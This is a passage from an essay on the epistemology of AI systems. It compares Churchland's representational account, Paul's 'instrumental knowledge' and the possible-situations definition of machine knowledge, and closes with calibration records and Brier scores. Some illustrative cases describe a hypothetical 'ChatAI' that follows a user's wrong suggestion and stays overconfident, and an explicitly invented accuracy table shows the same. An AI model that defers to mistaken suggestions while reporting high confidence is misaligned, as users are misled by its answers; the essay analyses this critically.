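Guarini and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that classified photographs of faces as male or female. The photographs were 64 × 91 pixels, so each network had 5,824 inputs, plus 60 hidden units and one output. File corruption reduced the set from 101 images to 89. They trained one network on 44 images and tested it on the other 45, then trained and tested a second network with the two sets swapped. Each network classified about 89 percent of the unseen faces correctly. Two more networks, started from different random weights and trained on all 89 images, classified every image correctly, but this shows only that they had fitted those images.

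The researchers then grouped the faces by how close together they lay in each network's space. The groupings differed considerably, even between networks that performed equally well. In Churchland's sense, these networks had different but equally successful theories. Two theories that contradict each other can't both be true, so representational success differs from truth in this respect. Guarini and colleagues thought Churchland might be happy to accept that.

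Their main objection is that we judge reliability without measuring distances between activations. If one network classifies almost every face correctly and another does badly, we call the first reliable and the second unreliable. We also say that a two-year-old knows how to tell boys from girls by their faces, even though we know nothing about how her brain does it.

Churchland could reply that any network that performs this well must have an accurate map. But if performance is the only evidence for the map, the map adds little to the definition of reliability. He could instead say that two networks with perfect scores might differ in representational success. In that case representational success seems irrelevant to reliability, since we would surely call both networks reliable.

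He might fall back on the claim that an accurate map *explains* why a network is reliable. Guarini and colleagues accept this for road maps. A driver whose map puts her exit 10 kilometres away when it is 100 metres away will probably miss it, and only one set of distances will get her there. With faces, many sets of distances seem to work equally well, so we can say only that the network has captured one of them.

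There is also the question of how to measure distance. Suppose that ChatAI has only two relevant activation values, and that Rome lies at (0, 0), Paris at (3, 3) and Milan at (5, 0). In a straight line, Paris is closer to Rome:

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, compared with 5 for Milan.

If the investigator adds up the horizontal and vertical distances instead, as a taxi driver would on a street grid, Milan is closer, at 5 compared with 6. Guarini and colleagues point out that we know which measure of distance matters on a road map but not in a network's space. Churchland could say that two activation patterns are similar if the later layers respond to them similarly. Similarity would then depend on what the network does with the patterns, and much of his contrast between maps and behaviour would disappear.

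The objection to defining reliability by maps seems right, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the networks had very different theories. Small changes in distance can change which faces are nearest neighbours, and so change the groupings a great deal. Comparing all the distances directly would have been more informative.

A network's internal similarities can also be useful to know, even if they don't define its reliability. If a network grouped faces mainly by hair length, an engineer who knew this could predict that it would fail on photographs of men with long hair, even if the test set contained none and the test score therefore didn't reveal the problem.

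### Instrumental knowledge

Paul's *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* (*Journal of Neuroscience*, January 2026) keeps the words "belief" and "knowledge" but qualifies them. She proposes that a machine can have *instrumental beliefs*. Reliable performance of a task justifies such a belief, and a machine with such justified beliefs can have *instrumental knowledge*. On her account, justification depends on what the system can do, so the machine needs neither conscious experience nor the ability to give reasons.

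Her example is Koraku-en, a landscape garden in Japan. Bob wants to visit it and asks ChatAI for directions. The famous Koraku-en is in Okayama, but Tokyo has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen, so a system that relied on the name alone might send him to the wrong city. Over 100 differently worded requests, ChatAI directs people to the right garden 97 times. On an account like Paul's, we could then say that ChatAI has a justified instrumental belief about where Koraku-en is, even though it has never been there, since this task doesn't require a visit.

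The verdict may differ for another task. If Bob asks what he will see from the bridge as he walks round the pond, and ChatAI is right only 40 times in 100, it lacks instrumental knowledge of the view. This distinction is sensible, and an evaluator who said only "ChatAI knows Koraku-en" would miss it. But the evaluator must now decide which task Bob's question belongs to, which is another form of the generality problem. The choice matters because "giving directions to Koraku-en", "giving directions in Japan" and "answering tourists" will have different success rates.

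The standard for instrumental belief may also be too easy to meet. A chess computer performs its task extremely well, so it would seem to have justified instrumental beliefs about the board. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) contrasts the narrow "beliefs" of such a computer, which concern only the game, with the vastly larger repertoire of belief-like states in language models. If both have instrumental beliefs, the term doesn't distinguish them. An evaluator could do so by asking how many different tasks a single state supports. For example, ChatAI's state about Koraku-en might help it give directions, estimate a train fare and correct a mistake in a guidebook.

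Paul assumes that language models lack *world models*, meaning internal representations of how things in the world are arranged and how they behave. The Othello network's representation of the board and Llama 2's representation of where cities are provide evidence against this as a general claim. However, the failures of the model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome suggest that such world models can be patchy.

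She also assumes that the models lack *functional linguistic competence*, the ability to use language to reason and get things done, as distinct from knowing its grammar. This assumption also now seems too strong, since the model that Slocum and colleagues taught a false baking temperature could apply that temperature to new tasks. Chen, Grimm and colleagues judge more generally, in their *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* review *Machine understanding*, that large language models appear to have some understanding of language. But the competence is uneven, as the answer "Florida" to the question about Tampa's state capital showed.

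If reliable performance is what justifies an instrumental belief, the account needs neither assumption. Suppose one version of ChatAI has memorised directions to Koraku-en and another has an internal map of Okayama. If they give directions there equally well, both beliefs are justified. The assumptions matter only for the further claim that instrumental knowledge is all that language models have. A world model might also affect how reliable a system is when conditions change. If a road closes, the version with the map could work out another route, while the version that memorised directions would probably send Bob to the closed road.

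### Knowledge as what a state rules out

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, contrasted two accounts of what it means for a machine to know a fact. In the usual account, the machine stores a sentence stating the fact or can derive it from sentences it stores. In his own *situated-automata* approach, whether the machine knows the fact depends on how its states correspond to the states of its environment over time.

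Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, applied the idea to the components of a system. They described a situation by the state of the environment together with the state of every component, and called this the *global state*. A component knows a proposition if the proposition is true in every possible global state in which that component is in the same state as it is now. In symbols, if s is the actual global state and sᵢ is the state of component i in it, then

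Kᵢp is true at s if and only if p is true at every possible s′ with s′ᵢ = sᵢ.

Kᵢp means that component i knows p. A global state is possible if it occurs at some time in at least one history the system could have.

Suppose a sensor can read "high" or "low", and reads "high" only when the temperature is above 20 °C. If it reads "high" at 25 °C, it knows that the temperature is above 20 °C, because that is true in every possible situation with that reading. It doesn't know that the temperature is above 22 °C, because it could also read "high" at 21 °C. If it reads "low", it may not know that the temperature is 20 °C or below, because the description doesn't rule out a "low" reading at higher temperatures.

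The sensor contains no sentence about temperature. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) gives a richer example. A memory location holds two numbers. The first shows whether the entry is valid, and the second is a lower bound on Fred's age, so the value [1, 14] carries the information that Fred is at least 14. If another location holds [1, 18], a circuit can combine the two by keeping the larger age. The designer knows that 18-year-olds can vote, so she can add a circuit that turns this value into the information that Fred can vote. She does the reasoning when she designs the machine, which then only has to update a few numbers.

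This concept has practical uses. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) describes a sender that repeatedly transmits a 0 or a 1 over an unreliable connection. Once the receiver gets the message, it knows which number the sender has. It then sends acknowledgements, and when one arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows. If the sender stops before then, the receiver may never get the message. An engineer can use these facts to decide when each machine should stop transmitting.

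The definition includes neither belief nor justification, because it doesn't require the component to take anything to be true or to have reached its state in any particular way. Fagin and colleagues admit that it may seem strange to think of wires as knowing facts, but they find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires. The knowledge is external in that the designer ascribes it while reasoning about the system, and the component need not be able to answer questions about it.

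This also explains why a component knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. If the temperature is above 20 °C in every situation compatible with the sensor's reading, it is also above 10 °C in all of them. Necessary truths hold in every situation, so if the designer's language can express arithmetic, the sensor knows that 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13. Attributing this knowledge to the sensor is harmless as a description of what the reading rules out, but it can't describe what the sensor could work out.

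### When the sensor sticks

Now suppose the sensor sometimes sticks and keeps reading "high" after the room has cooled to 15 °C. A "high" reading is then compatible with 15 °C, so the sensor doesn't know that the room is above 20 °C. This is true even when the room is at 25 °C and the sensor is working perfectly, and even if it sticks only once in a million readings. Goldman's theory is much more tolerant of such errors.

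A designer can restore the sensor's knowledge by excluding situations in which it sticks from those she considers possible. But whether the sensor knows the temperature is above 20 °C then depends on her assumptions as well as on the sensor. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi stressed that what machines can know depends, often in subtle ways, on such assumptions, including whether a component can forget and whether the environment affects communication. The designer can also define a notion of *belief* by counting only situations in which the sensor works normally. A stuck sensor then falsely believes that the temperature is above 20 °C. It would still believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

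Another remedy is to use probabilities. Suppose that the temperature was above 20 °C for 990 of 1,000 "high" readings and the sensor was stuck for the other 10. A "high" reading then makes it 99 percent probable that the temperature is above 20 °C.

The engineer adds a second sensor, which reads "low" on 2 of the 990 warm occasions and 9 of the 10 cold ones. The two sensors therefore disagree in this way on 11 occasions, of which only 2 were warm. When the first reads "high" and the second reads "low", the probability that it is above 20 °C is

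2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 0.18.

In the original version of the theory, adding a component can never remove information. If one location carries the information that p and another carries the information that q, the pair carries both. This doesn't hold in the probabilistic version, where, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling note, a condition can be highly probable given one component's state and highly improbable given the states of others. They saw this as a problem because engineers want to design components separately and then combine them. To address it, Rosenschein and Michal Irani had the designer limit how much such probabilities can change. But such changes are useful to an evaluator, because a "low" reading that removes the support provided by a "high" one behaves much like a defeater.

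### The answer about Rome

To apply this definition to ChatAI, the engineer has to choose a component and a set of possible situations. If Rome is the capital of Italy in every situation she includes, then every component of every machine counts as knowing that it is, even a toaster's heating element. She therefore has to include situations in which Italy has a different capital. Suppose that in one of them Italy moved its capital to Milan just after ChatAI's training ended. ChatAI would be in the same state in that situation and would still answer "Rome", so by this definition it doesn't know that Rome is the capital today.

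The choice of component matters because a system can hold information that it doesn't use. Suppose Bob pastes in an article that could say "Rome" only if Rome were the capital, and then suggests Milan. The prompt is part of ChatAI's state, so under this concept ChatAI as a whole knows that Rome is the capital, even if it follows Bob and answers "Milan". The concept can't describe what is wrong with ChatAI, or with Carla, who also ignored good evidence. The engineer does better to treat the answer alone as the component and ask whether the model would produce "Rome" only if Rome were the capital.

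On Churchland's account, an evaluator would ask whether ChatAI represents Rome in the right place among cities and governments, and whether the mechanism that put it there is generally reliable. On Paul's account, the evaluator would ask how well ChatAI performs when people rely on it for capitals. ChatAI could do well on either account even if Italy might one day move its capital. That seems right, since nobody takes that possibility as a reason to deny that Alice's belief is justified.

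Suppose ChatAI is asked for the capital of Italy and gets "Rome" right by luck, because it names the largest city in each country. If the answer is the component, the possible-situations definition implies that ChatAI doesn't know the capital, provided the list includes a situation in which Rome is the largest city but not the capital. On Paul's account, whether it knows depends on whether the task is to name capitals in general or only those that are also the largest city. Churchland can say that going by size is an unreliable way of placing capitals, but he also has to specify the range of cases.

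ChatAI might give inconsistent answers, naming Rome when Bob asks for Italy's capital and Milan when he asks for the city from which Italy is governed. Churchland's account describes this well, since the two questions should produce nearby points but evidently don't. Paul counts it as poor performance if both questions belong to one task. Under the possible-situations definition, a designer can say only that ChatAI's second answer doesn't express knowledge. A component can know only what is true, so it can't know both that Rome is the capital and that it isn't. To describe conflicting states, the designer has to add the notion of belief or something like it.

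**Defeat** is the hardest of these to express. Goldman's theory can count ChatAI's belief about Rome as unjustified when ChatAI ignores its developers' false warning of a fault. But if ChatAI's task is to name capitals, ignoring the false warning improves its performance, and its map of Europe is just as accurate. Paul or Churchland could account for the defeater by widening the task, or the mechanism, to include responding to warnings. The strict possible-situations definition cannot express defeat, because adding the warning to ChatAI's state can only add information. The probabilistic version can express it, as with the two sensors.

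### Records of accuracy and calibration

An evaluator might avoid all these concepts and record only how often a system is right on each type of question and how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A system is *calibrated* if, for example, 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are true. Guarini and colleagues' argument supports this approach, because they judged reliability by behaviour.

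Here is an invented record for 200 questions about national capitals, which the evaluator put to ChatAI in four ways:

| How she asked | Right | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 198 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| In unusual words | 180 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| While suggesting a wrong city | 140 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| After a developer's warning of a fault | 74 | 0.37 | 0.98 |

The record describes ChatAI's inconsistency without using the word "believes". ChatAI answered at least 18 questions correctly when they were worded plainly and incorrectly when they were worded unusually, and its confidence hardly changed. The third row shows that it accepts bad suggestions without becoming less confident.

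The last row shows something like defeat. Suppose the fault described in the warning was real for 180 of the 200 questions. ChatAI got 54 of those right, and it got all 20 right when the warning was false. Over the whole row, it remained 98 percent confident while being right 37 percent of the time. Ignoring such warnings is therefore a bad policy, though it would seem sensible to someone who looked only at the 20 questions where the warning was false. A reliabilist could explain in much the same way why the belief about Rome was unjustified.

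So a good record can do much of what the revised concepts do, and for Paul's account it supplies most of the justification. "Instrumental belief" adds the claim that one state underlies success at several tasks. An engineer could test this claim by changing the state that leads the system to place Koraku-en in Okayama. If the claim is right, both ChatAI's directions and its estimate of the train fare should change.

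A system can be calibrated without its confidence showing which answers are guesses. The earlier example had 900 recalled answers, with an accuracy of 0.99, and 100 guesses, with an accuracy of 0.59. If ChatAI reports a confidence of 0.95 for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but Bob can't use that confidence to tell which answers it guessed.

The *Brier score* detects this weakness. To calculate it, the evaluator subtracts 1 from the stated confidence if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, squares the result, and averages over all the answers. Lower scores are better. Reporting 0.95 every time gives

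0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

If ChatAI instead reports 0.99 when it recalls an answer and 0.59 when it guesses, the score falls to

0.9 × (0.99 × 0.01) + 0.1 × (0.59 × 0.41) ≈ 0.033.

Even this score covers many answers at once. If ChatAI guessed "Rome" by naming Italy's largest city, the guess counts as a success in the first row of the table, just like the answers it recalled. The evaluator might discover the guessing rule by separating the questions where the capital is the largest city from those where it isn't. To find out whether ChatAI used that rule for *Italy*, she would have to trace what produced this answer. She could then add separate rows for recalled and guessed answers, but those rows would classify ChatAI's internal processes as well as the questions, and she would again have to decide which process counts.
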